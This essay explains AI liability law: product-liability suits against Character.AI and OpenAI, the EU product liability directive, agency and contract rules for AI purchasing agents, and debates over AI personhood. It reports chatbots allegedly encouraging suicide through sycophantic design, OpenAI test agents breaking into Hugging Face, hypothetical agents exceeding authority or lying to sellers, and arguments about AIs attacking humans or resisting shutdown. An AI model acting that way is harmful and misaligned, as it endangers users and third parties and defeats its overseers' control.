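A suitcase may have a flaw in its design, such as a weak handle on every copy, or a flaw in one copy, such as a bad weld. Copies of an AI model are identical, so claims against AI companies mostly concern a flaw in the design or a missing warning. An early 2026 article on Mondaq, written from the defence side, describes two tests that claimants in the United States use to argue that a design is defective. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the risk-benefit test if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits.

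Suppose an AI companion service has a million users. The developer could add a safeguard that spots users in danger and puts them in touch with a person, at a cost of $3 million in all. Five users a year come to serious harm without the safeguard, and two would with it. If each harm is valued at $10 million, the comparison is

cost of the safeguard = $3 million
harm prevented = 3 × $10 million = $30 million.

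The developer has saved $3 per user by exposing each user to $30 of avoidable harm, on average. Leaving the safeguard out is therefore a defect under the risk-benefit test.

The developer can challenge the figures by arguing that they should include the harm to the service when a safeguard keeps interrupting people who are in no danger. If the average user loses $27 worth of usefulness, the full cost of the safeguard reaches $30 a user and there is no longer a case for a defect.

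A claimant also has to prove that the defect caused her own harm. The safeguard would have prevented three of the five harms, so if nothing else is known about her case, there is a 60% chance that it would have protected her. That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Now suppose instead that 15 users were harmed without the safeguard and 12 would have been harmed with it. The safeguard still prevents three harms and is just as worthwhile, but the chance that it would have protected any particular victim is only 20%. To win, she would need evidence about her own conversations.

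Strict liability therefore doesn't make a developer pay for every harm. The two users the safeguard would not have protected can't recover damages on this ground. The risk-benefit test is close to the test for negligence, which also weighs a precaution against the harm it prevents. If a court decided that the companion was a service, the claimant could still use the same figures to sue for negligence, but she would also have to show that a reasonably careful company would have known about the danger and acted on it.

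### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal district court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character A.I., whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service.

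Florida's strict liability rule comes from an influential legal summary that never defines "product" but gives examples of objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. A later edition defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes things such as electricity if people buy and use them in a similar way to tangible property.

The court found that other judges had distinguished between a thing and the ideas it carries. Courts had refused to apply product liability to the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books that people blamed for deaths. They had disagreed about social media platforms. In a Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed.

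Garcia's complaint included both kinds of allegation. She objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She alleged that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design defects. The court held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

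The court also let claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate its models (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, 2025).

Lawyers disagree about how much this decided. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* takes the broad view stated in its title. The Mondaq article reads the decision more narrowly, saying the court left open whether the chatbot was a product. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope.

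The order supports something between the first two. The court answered the legal question for claims about design, but it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before she had to prove them. A ruling by one federal trial judge also does not bind other courts. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech, but the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

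The distinction between design and expression may be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. If a booking system pays an airline twice, the second payment expresses no idea, so the system's seller can't easily compare it to a sentence in a book. Agency strengthens this part of the argument that AI is a product.

### The cases against OpenAI

Most of the American litigation now concerns ChatGPT. An order of 3 February 2026 in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together separate lawsuits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and blame a "sycophantic" design that tends to agree with users. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service".

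The article argues that the outcome would depend on that description if the court accepted it. Accepting it would probably end the strict liability claims, but negligence claims don't require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The order coordinating the ChatGPT cases did not decide what ChatGPT is. OpenAI suffered an early defeat in April, when a federal judge refused to throw out a suit over a murder-suicide, but that ruling doesn't bear on the question either. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit* reports that the argument he rejected was about a parallel case in a state court.

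The state of Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (National Law Review, 2026) lists strict liability among the ten counts, along with negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Those states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). A state can make that argument under consumer law whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

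OpenAI has disputed the product label most directly in the suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Victims and their families say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026). The claimants amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI moved to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the product argument by early December.

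The claims about facts ChatGPT gave the gunman look weak under the distinction in Garcia, since facts are close to the ideas and expressions that the Florida court excluded. A claim that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to detect signs of planned violence and stop responding would be stronger. One of the complaints also alleges negligent entrustment, which people usually bring against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. Under that theory, ChatGPT is a thing the gunman was given, and the fault lies in letting him have it.

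Congress could settle by statute whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify certain AI systems as products and allow claims against both developers and deployers. It had not passed by early 2026, and there is no sign that it has passed since. On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties argued that the makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

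### Europe puts the label in a statute

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems in that definition, whether the software is on a device, in the cloud or supplied by subscription. An argument like OpenAI's, that it sells a software-based service, would not keep an AI system outside these rules. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but a product counts as new if it is substantially modified, including through an AI system's continued learning.

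Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this behaviour causes. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect was caused by software or an update that it still controls.

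If the Lisbon booking system injured someone, the travel company would count as a manufacturer because it sells the system under its own name. The AI company would also be liable if a defect in the model it supplied made the whole system defective. The injured person could claim full compensation from either company, and neither could exclude this liability in its terms of service. If the travel company had instead built its system on a free model that volunteers released outside any business, it would be liable for defects in the model and the volunteers would not.

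Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Because this is hard with AI, the directive allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if there was an obvious malfunction. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is likely to have caused the damage. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

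The United Kingdom may follow. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, included the question of extending the Act to intangible software in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), and it published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026. According to its *Product liability* page, the proposals would define products to include software, AI systems and the design features of online platforms, and would let courts presume a defect in cases with exceptional problems of evidence. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

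### Can a choice be a defect?

A statute can classify an AI agent as a product, but a court still has to decide what makes an agent defective. Suppose the booking system puts the customer in a cheap hotel where a balcony gives way and she breaks her leg. Two guests had complained about the balcony in online reviews. The system had read those reviews along with 200 favourable ones, and it had a budget of €400.

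The hotel is the obvious defendant, but she may also want to sue the travel company. Its software compared hotels and picked one, as it was supposed to, so it didn't malfunction in the usual sense. The EU directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. Nobody can point to a line of code that caused the software's choice. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* calls this a general problem for design-defect claims against language models, because developers often can't explain a particular output in the detail that the traditional analysis requires.

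Her lawyers could look at how often the system makes such choices. They might give it the same request 1,000 times, then repeat the test with an added instruction to reject hotels with unresolved safety complaints. If the original system picks the dangerous hotel 60 times and the altered one picks it six times, then

(60 − 6) / 60 = 90%

of such bookings would not have happened under the safer design. The instruction would cost almost nothing. With this evidence, the claimant has both a feasible alternative and an estimate of the chance that it would have protected her, without having to explain how the model works.

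Running the test requires the version of the model that made the booking, its instructions and a record of the web pages it read. The companies may hold all of these or may have deleted them, so the outcome could depend on disclosure rules. The altered system might also make new mistakes, such as sending more customers to remote hotels that they have to reach on foot at night, and a fair comparison has to count any resulting injuries.

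Product law can deal with an AI agent's choices if someone can compare its design with another. It is less suited to judging a single hard decision. When a human travel agent makes one, a court asks what a reasonable agent would have done with the same information. A court could ask the same about software, but it would then be judging conduct, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

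### Conduct that nobody foresaw

In negligence cases, a developer may have a good defence if it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. But courts usually consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. The judge in Garcia held that a company has a duty of care if its activity creates a foreseeable risk that the company can control.

Both sides of the argument appear in the dispute over the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered during a test in July 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has described the agents as able to "take dangerous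 actions that no human directed". Both statements could be true, just as a dog owner who knows that her dog bites and that the gate is open can foresee an attack without knowing who will be bitten.

California based its case on public nuisance and unfair business practices, which avoids a problem with product liability. Strict liability can protect bystanders as well as buyers, but it applies to things that a company distributes, and these agents were being tested. Similarly, under the EU directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can.

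The EU rules go further than negligence for products on the market, because unexpected behaviour is not in itself an excuse. But they keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit it. It is unclear how this defence will apply to agents. A developer can often say that no test would have revealed a particular mistake, but the defence will usually fail if the defect is taken to be a known tendency to take unauthorised actions. Each published incident makes it harder for later developers to argue that a defect could not have been discovered.

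### Money that an agent loses

An AI agent is most likely to harm someone by wasting their money, and product liability covers this badly. The EU directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that doesn't follow from any of these. The table applies the rules to invented examples, assuming each claimant can prove a defect.

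| What the agent does | Loss | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the same flight twice | €180 | No, only money is lost |
| Sends her savings to a fraudster | €8,000 | No, only money is lost |
| Turns off the heating in a frost, so the pipes burst | €8,000 of damage to her home | Yes |
| Deletes her family photographs | €300 to recover them | Yes |
| Deletes her firm's customer records | €8,000 to rebuild them | No, the data are for professional use |

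Equally bad decisions by the same system could cause both €8,000 losses at home, yet she can recover only one. American law has similar limits. The Mondaq article describes a New York case in which a judge dismissed claims about addictive online gambling because state law required a physical injury for a product liability claim.

A bank might not make up the difference. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news article, reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses themselves. A rule like that divides losses between the bank and its customer, and doesn't by itself stop her from suing the company that sold her the agent. The directive leaves claims under contract and other national rules untouched. But the seller's terms may limit what it owes her on those claims, though they can't limit its liability under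 the directive. If an agent loses €180, going to court will often cost more than she could recover.

Businesses are in a similar position even when the damage is physical. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that software sold only between businesses falls largely outside the EU regime. So if a faulty model forced the travel company to refund thousands of customers, the travel company would have to rely on its contract with the AI company.

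These exclusions are old. One broken machine can cause small financial losses to a great many people, and courts have worried about liability with no clear limit. They have generally left such losses to contracts, in which buyer and seller can set a price for the risk. This approach makes sense for a lathe, but less so for a system whose purpose is to spend money on behalf of someone who never negotiated the terms.

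### Should the maker bear the risk?

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed limiting AI developers' liability. Developers could opt into certification by private bodies under government supervision, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. One argument for such protection is that a language model has millions of uses and its developer can't anticipate the worst of them, whereas the maker of a water heater knows what people will do with it. Another is that juries in different states may reach different verdicts on the same design, so a developer can't tell in advance what would be safe enough.

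Liability could also lead developers to withdraw services that do more good than harm. Suppose a free AI service is worth $100 a year to each user and brings its developer $10 in advertising revenue. If the developer had to pay for all the harm that anyone did with the service, at an average of $15 a user, it would lose $5 on each user. It might then shut the service down, and society would lose $100 of benefit for each user to avoid $15 of harm.

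The usual reply is that the maker is best placed to bear the risk. In the example, the developer could charge each user $6 a year and stay in business. A $10 million loss would ruin a family, but a million users could cover it by paying $10 more each. The developer also knows the system best and can change it, so having to pay for damage gives the developer a reason to find the problems first. This is the reasoning behind the EU directive, whose preamble describes liability without fault as the "sole means" of dividing the risks of modern technology fairly.

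The reply has weak points. A developer that gives its model away has no users to charge. Spreading losses through prices also works best when accidents are rare and independent, like the three avoidable harms among a million users. Copies of an AI agent make the same mistakes, so one bad update could cause more damage than the developer and its insurers could pay for. And the developer isn't always the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. The travel company decides whether its system may spend €5,000 without asking, and the developer may never learn of that decision.

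Much of the disagreement is about misuse. The argument for shielding developers from liability is strongest when a person asks for ordinary facts and uses them to commit a crime, because it is hard to say what the developer should have built differently. The argument is much weaker when an agent harms someone while doing an ordinary job, because there is no wrongdoer to blame and the user didn't choose the harmful step. The more an agent decides for itself, the more often harm will be of this second kind. Liability also requires a defect, which answers part of the objection, since a developer that has taken every worthwhile precaution should not have to pay.

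European politicians are having a version of this argument. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault under national law, including for losses that product liability doesn't cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026, when socialist and Green members called for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. She wants a law that also covers development and testing, which would include incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

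Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them. But these fines don't compensate a person whose savings an agent has sent to a fraudster.

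## Can the law treat AI as an agent without making it a person?

Product liability leaves most purely financial losses to contract law, and an AI agent that shops for someone regularly makes contracts. Suppose a café owner wants 10 chairs, but his AI purchasing system orders 100 and the seller ships them the same afternoon. The owner accepts only 10, and the seller spends $1,800, or $20 a chair, collecting the other 90 and finding another buyer. Whether the owner owes the seller that money depends partly on whether a court treats the system as his tool, his agent or a legal person.

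### One order under three regimes

If the system is a tool, the order is the owner's own message, just as if he had typed an extra zero. It normally binds him if the seller reasonably believed he meant it. American contract law lets people out of some contracts they made by mistake, but the owner has to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal, that it hurts him materially, and that he had not taken on the risk of it. He also has to show either that the seller had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the order would be unconscionable. If the seller knew that the café seats 12 people, the owner has a good case. If the order looked like any other from a growing restaurant business, he will probably owe the $1,800.

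If the system is an agent, the court asks about authority. The owner told it to buy 10 chairs, so it had no actual authority to buy 100. It may still have had apparent authority, which depends on what the owner led the seller to believe. Suppose he had told the seller that the system handled all his buying, and had paid without complaint for earlier orders of 60 tables and 80 lamps. The seller could reasonably think that 100 chairs were within its authority, and the order would bind the owner. It would also bind him if he learned of the mistake and put all 100 chairs in the café anyway, because a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal ratifies it.

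A human agent who exceeds his authority usually has to compensate the other party himself, because the law treats him as having promised that he had the authority he claimed. Software has no assets to pay with, so if its owner isn't bound by the contract, the other party bears the loss.

If the system is a legal person that trades on its own account, the seller can sue it and collect whatever it owns, which the table assumes is $500.

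| How the law treats the system | Facts | Who bears the $1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Seller had no reason to suspect a mistake | Owner |
| Tool | Seller had reason to know of the mistake | Seller |
| Agent | Order was within its apparent authority | Owner |
| Agent | It had no authority and the owner did not ratify | Seller |
| Person trading for itself | It owns $500 | System pays $500, seller bears $1,300 |

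Treating the system as a tool often leads to the same result as treating it as an agent, because a seller who has reason to think an order is a mistake can rarely claim to have believed that the system had authority to place it. The results can differ when an order looks normal but the owner has done nothing to suggest that the system is authorized to act for him. Even then, a court might decide that he gave it apparent authority by letting it use the café's name and payment card.

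Personhood doesn't remove the rules on authority either, since human employees are both persons and agents. If the system were a person buying on its owner's behalf, an authorised order would still bind the owner, and an unauthorised one would leave the seller with a claim against the system's $500.

### Electronic agents in American contract law

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for American states, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* section, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The café owner therefore can't avoid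 the contract just by proving that he was asleep.

The drafters' commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. This is consistent with general agency law, in which an agent must be a person. So the café's order falls under the first regime, although the term "agent" comes from the second. But the drafters expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

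The Act also has a rule about errors, but it doesn't help the café owner because it covers errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's program. A shopper who mistypes an order on a website, for example, can cancel it if the site gave her no chance to correct it, provided she reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions about returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The ordinary law of mistake applies when the buyer's own program makes the error.

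That law often depends on what each side knew, which is awkward if both sides used software. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake that the firm must have known about. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so most of the judges considered what the programmer was thinking when he wrote the code. He had set the extreme price as a precaution against missing market data, without expecting to exploit anyone's mistake, and the firm won. If a language model works out its own procedure after receiving a request, what its programmer knew will be much less informative.

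### Responsibility for what an AI says and does

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal decided who was responsible for a chatbot's bad advice. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*) and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

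In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the airline denied that it was liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). In his view, the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. A post on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

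California bars a similar defence by statute. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). They can still argue that something else caused the harm.

Employment law offers a stricter model. If a driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, his employer has to pay, even if it chose and trained him well. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could not defend itself by showing that it had picked a reputable system. But an employer is normally liable in this way only if the employee did something wrong, and it is not obvious what would count as carelessness by software.

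Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI's behaviour by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Many rules in criminal law, copyright and the law of speech depend on what someone intended. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so a company could otherwise escape those rules by using AI in place of staff. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible, not the programs themselves.

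Suppose the café's purchasing system falsely tells the seller that a rival has offered the same chairs for $60. The seller drops the price from $80 to $65 and loses $150 on 10 chairs. Fraud usually requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The owner didn't know about the statement, and a court may doubt that software knows anything, so on a traditional reading there may be no fraud.

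An objective standard would avoid the question of what the system knew. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to answer it with a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular rule. They separate an AI system's legal status from whose conduct its behaviour counts as. A court could attribute the false statement to the café owner without deciding that the system is a person, and they think this can serve the practical purposes for which people want AI personhood. Attributing the statement to the owner would be harsh if he had told the system never to lie, so a court might reasonably require some fault in how he chose or supervised it.

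In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt also draws on agency law but warns that its usual remedies may not work. Principals traditionally rely on incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. These are harder to use on a system that makes decisions people can't easily interpret and could place 1,000 orders before its owner notices. Kolt therefore wants liability rules along with ways to make agents more visible, such as identifiers and activity logs. In the café case, a log might show that the owner asked for 10 chairs and that the system ordered 10 packs after reading that each pack held 10.

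*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. The law could then place duties on AI systems without giving them rights. Such duties would work mainly through design, since a system that refuses to make a fraudulent claim prevents the fraud a court would otherwise have to punish.

### Property that acts

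Roman law shows that making binding deals doesn't logically require personhood. It classed enslaved people as property and did not let them own anything, but many ran shops, ships and other businesses. An owner could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for an enslaved person to manage. The fund legally belonged to the owner, but people who made contracts with the enslaved person could sue the owner for up to its value, minus anything the enslaved person owed him. The owner also had to pay for any benefit he had received from the deal. If he had authorised the transaction, or put the enslaved person in charge of that line of business, he was liable for the whole debt.

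Under these rules, if the café owner had given his purchasing system a fund of $1,200 and the system owed him $200 of it, he would pay the seller at most $1,000 of the $1,800. If he had put the system in charge of all his buying, he would pay the full amount. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a similar "digital peculium" for robots. It would work best if sellers could check the fund first and turn down an $8,000 order from a system backed by only $1,000.

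The precedent is a legal technique from an atrocious institution. Enslaved people were human beings whom Roman law wrongly treated as things, so that classification is no evidence about what AI is. There are also practical differences. An enslaved person could often hope to buy freedom with the *peculium*, which was a reason to manage it well. When an enslaved person injured someone, the owner could hand over the enslaved person instead of paying damages, whereas handing over a copy of a program would cost its owner almost nothing.

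Animals are another kind of property that acts. Under a traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful he was, while a dog owner is strictly liable only if she knew that her dog was unusually dangerous. Neither rule requires a court to work out what the animal intended. Lawmakers could sort AI systems by risk in the same way. But animals don't buy things for their owners, so the law on animals doesn't help a court decide whether an AI system had authority to make a purchase.

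### Companies are owned and are also persons

A company is a legal person, even though it has no mind and shareholders own it through their shares. So something can be owned and mindless and still be a person in law. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, describes personhood as a changeable definition that the law has already extended to companies.

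Companies act through people, however. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reprints part of the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan traces nonhuman legal persons over two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes with no identifiable human in charge. Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with them, and that the real issue is enforcement. If nobody can find out who launched a purchasing system, declaring the system a person helps the seller only if the system has assets that a court can seize.

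### Should an AI own property and make its own contracts?

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) quotes the resolution's suggestion that robots' autonomy might call for a new legal category. The resolution was not binding, and in 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Later official documents tend to warn against treating AI as human.

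The most ambitious recent argument for AI rights is based on human safety. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers future AI systems that are as capable as people and have long-term goals that humans do not share. Humans and AIs might then each have reason to attack first. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks, 4 if only it attacks, 0 if only the other attacks, and 1 if both attack. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the other attacks.

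Salib and Goldstein would give such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. If trade then adds 5 to each side's payoff while peace lasts, peace is worth 8 and a surprise attack is still worth only 4. Attacking remains the best response to being attacked, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The rights must be enforceable, because otherwise an AI that finishes a job has no assurance that the developer will pay it instead of deleting it.

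Their argument requires AI to have durable goals of its own, but not consciousness. Current systems may lack such goals. The argument also requires trade to stay more valuable than conquest. If a very powerful AI could gain 10 by taking everything, gaining 8 from trade would not deter it. Property would also give it resources for an attack.

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that lawmakers could make AI a legal person, but argue that this would be unnecessary and would make it harder for injured people to get redress. Among other things, they worry that people would use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose one in 20 of the café owner's orders goes wrong, causing a loss of $1,800. If he is liable, these mistakes cost him an average of $90 per order. If the orders are instead placed by an AI person that holds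 only $500, and he restores that sum after each failure, he loses an average of $25 per order and sellers bear the other $65.

Sellers could respond by asking for a deposit, but a cyclist run over by an AI person's delivery robot has no chance to ask for one beforehand. Lawmakers could require AI persons to carry insurance, but they could just as well require the owner to carry it, which supports the claim that personhood is unnecessary.

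In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish human personhood from corporate personhood and reject both for current AI. They argue that human personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences, and that today's systems are unlikely to have one. Besides the moral question of whether AI has interests of its own, there is a legal question of which entity would be the person, since many copies of a model can act at once. If 50 copies buy for the café, a court would have to decide whether the person is the model, one running copy or the account that holds the $500.

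They object that company-style personhood would lead to further rights. Unlike companies, AI systems can argue for their own rights, and people easily come to see them as human. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that AI systems with a right to vote could soon outnumber human voters, because developers can copy them. The history of companies only partly supports this argument. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including some rights to spend money on politics, but American states don't let them vote for president.

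Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) reject robot rights more fundamentally. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, they argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. This objection is stronger against human-style rights than against company-style ones, since the law already gives rights to companies and rivers.

Some safety researchers also fear that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law already balances even fundamental rights against public safety. They think it would permit an off-switch that suspends a system and stores its weights and state so that someone can restart it later, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This legal claim leaves open whether a capable system could prevent people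 from using the switch, which owning property might make easier.

### State bans on AI personhood

At least four American states have passed laws that rule out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists those of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

Idaho's law, published in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", but it preserves the status of existing companies and municipalities. Tennessee excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person" in its code. The sponsors' reasons included attempts to run chatbots for public office and the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives,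 according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

Legislators have proposed similar laws in Oklahoma, Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, had said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that by June he was looking for ways to bring back some of his ideas, so the bill seems to have failed.

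All four states with bans have also adopted the law on electronic agents, so a purchasing system in Tennessee can form a binding contract for a café even though the system is not a person. The bans rule out only the third regime.

In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost objects that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date or scientific review. Some of the bills also declare that AI is not conscious, but a vote can't determine whether that is true. Rost suggests a ten-year limit, after which lawmakers would have to renew the ban. A later legislature can repeal any of these laws, so "permanently" is too strong, but legislatures rarely reconsider old statutes. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court.

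### Companies run by AI

An AI system might gain many of a person's powers by running a company, without becoming a person itself. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an argument by the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki that American law may already allow this. Someone would set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts software in charge, and leave the company. A ban like Idaho's might not prevent this, because the company would be the legal person, not the software. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI from owning property, managing bank accounts and serving as a company executive, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Even then, a human executive could approve whatever the software recommended.

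Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. Hoel's claim that the AI would inherit all the company's rights is too strong in law, because a chief executive doesn't acquire a company's property or rights by managing it. But if no human could overrule the AI, it would control how the company used those rights.

If a company of this kind ordered the 100 chairs, the seller would have someone to sue, but no director to question about how an order for 10 became 100. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of AI systems. They also want the systems registered, with records of their decisions that people can read in court. Delaware could also require the company to hold enough money to cover its orders, which would matter more to a seller who had lost $1,300.

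## Is it a mistake, or a wrong, to treat AI as a commodity?

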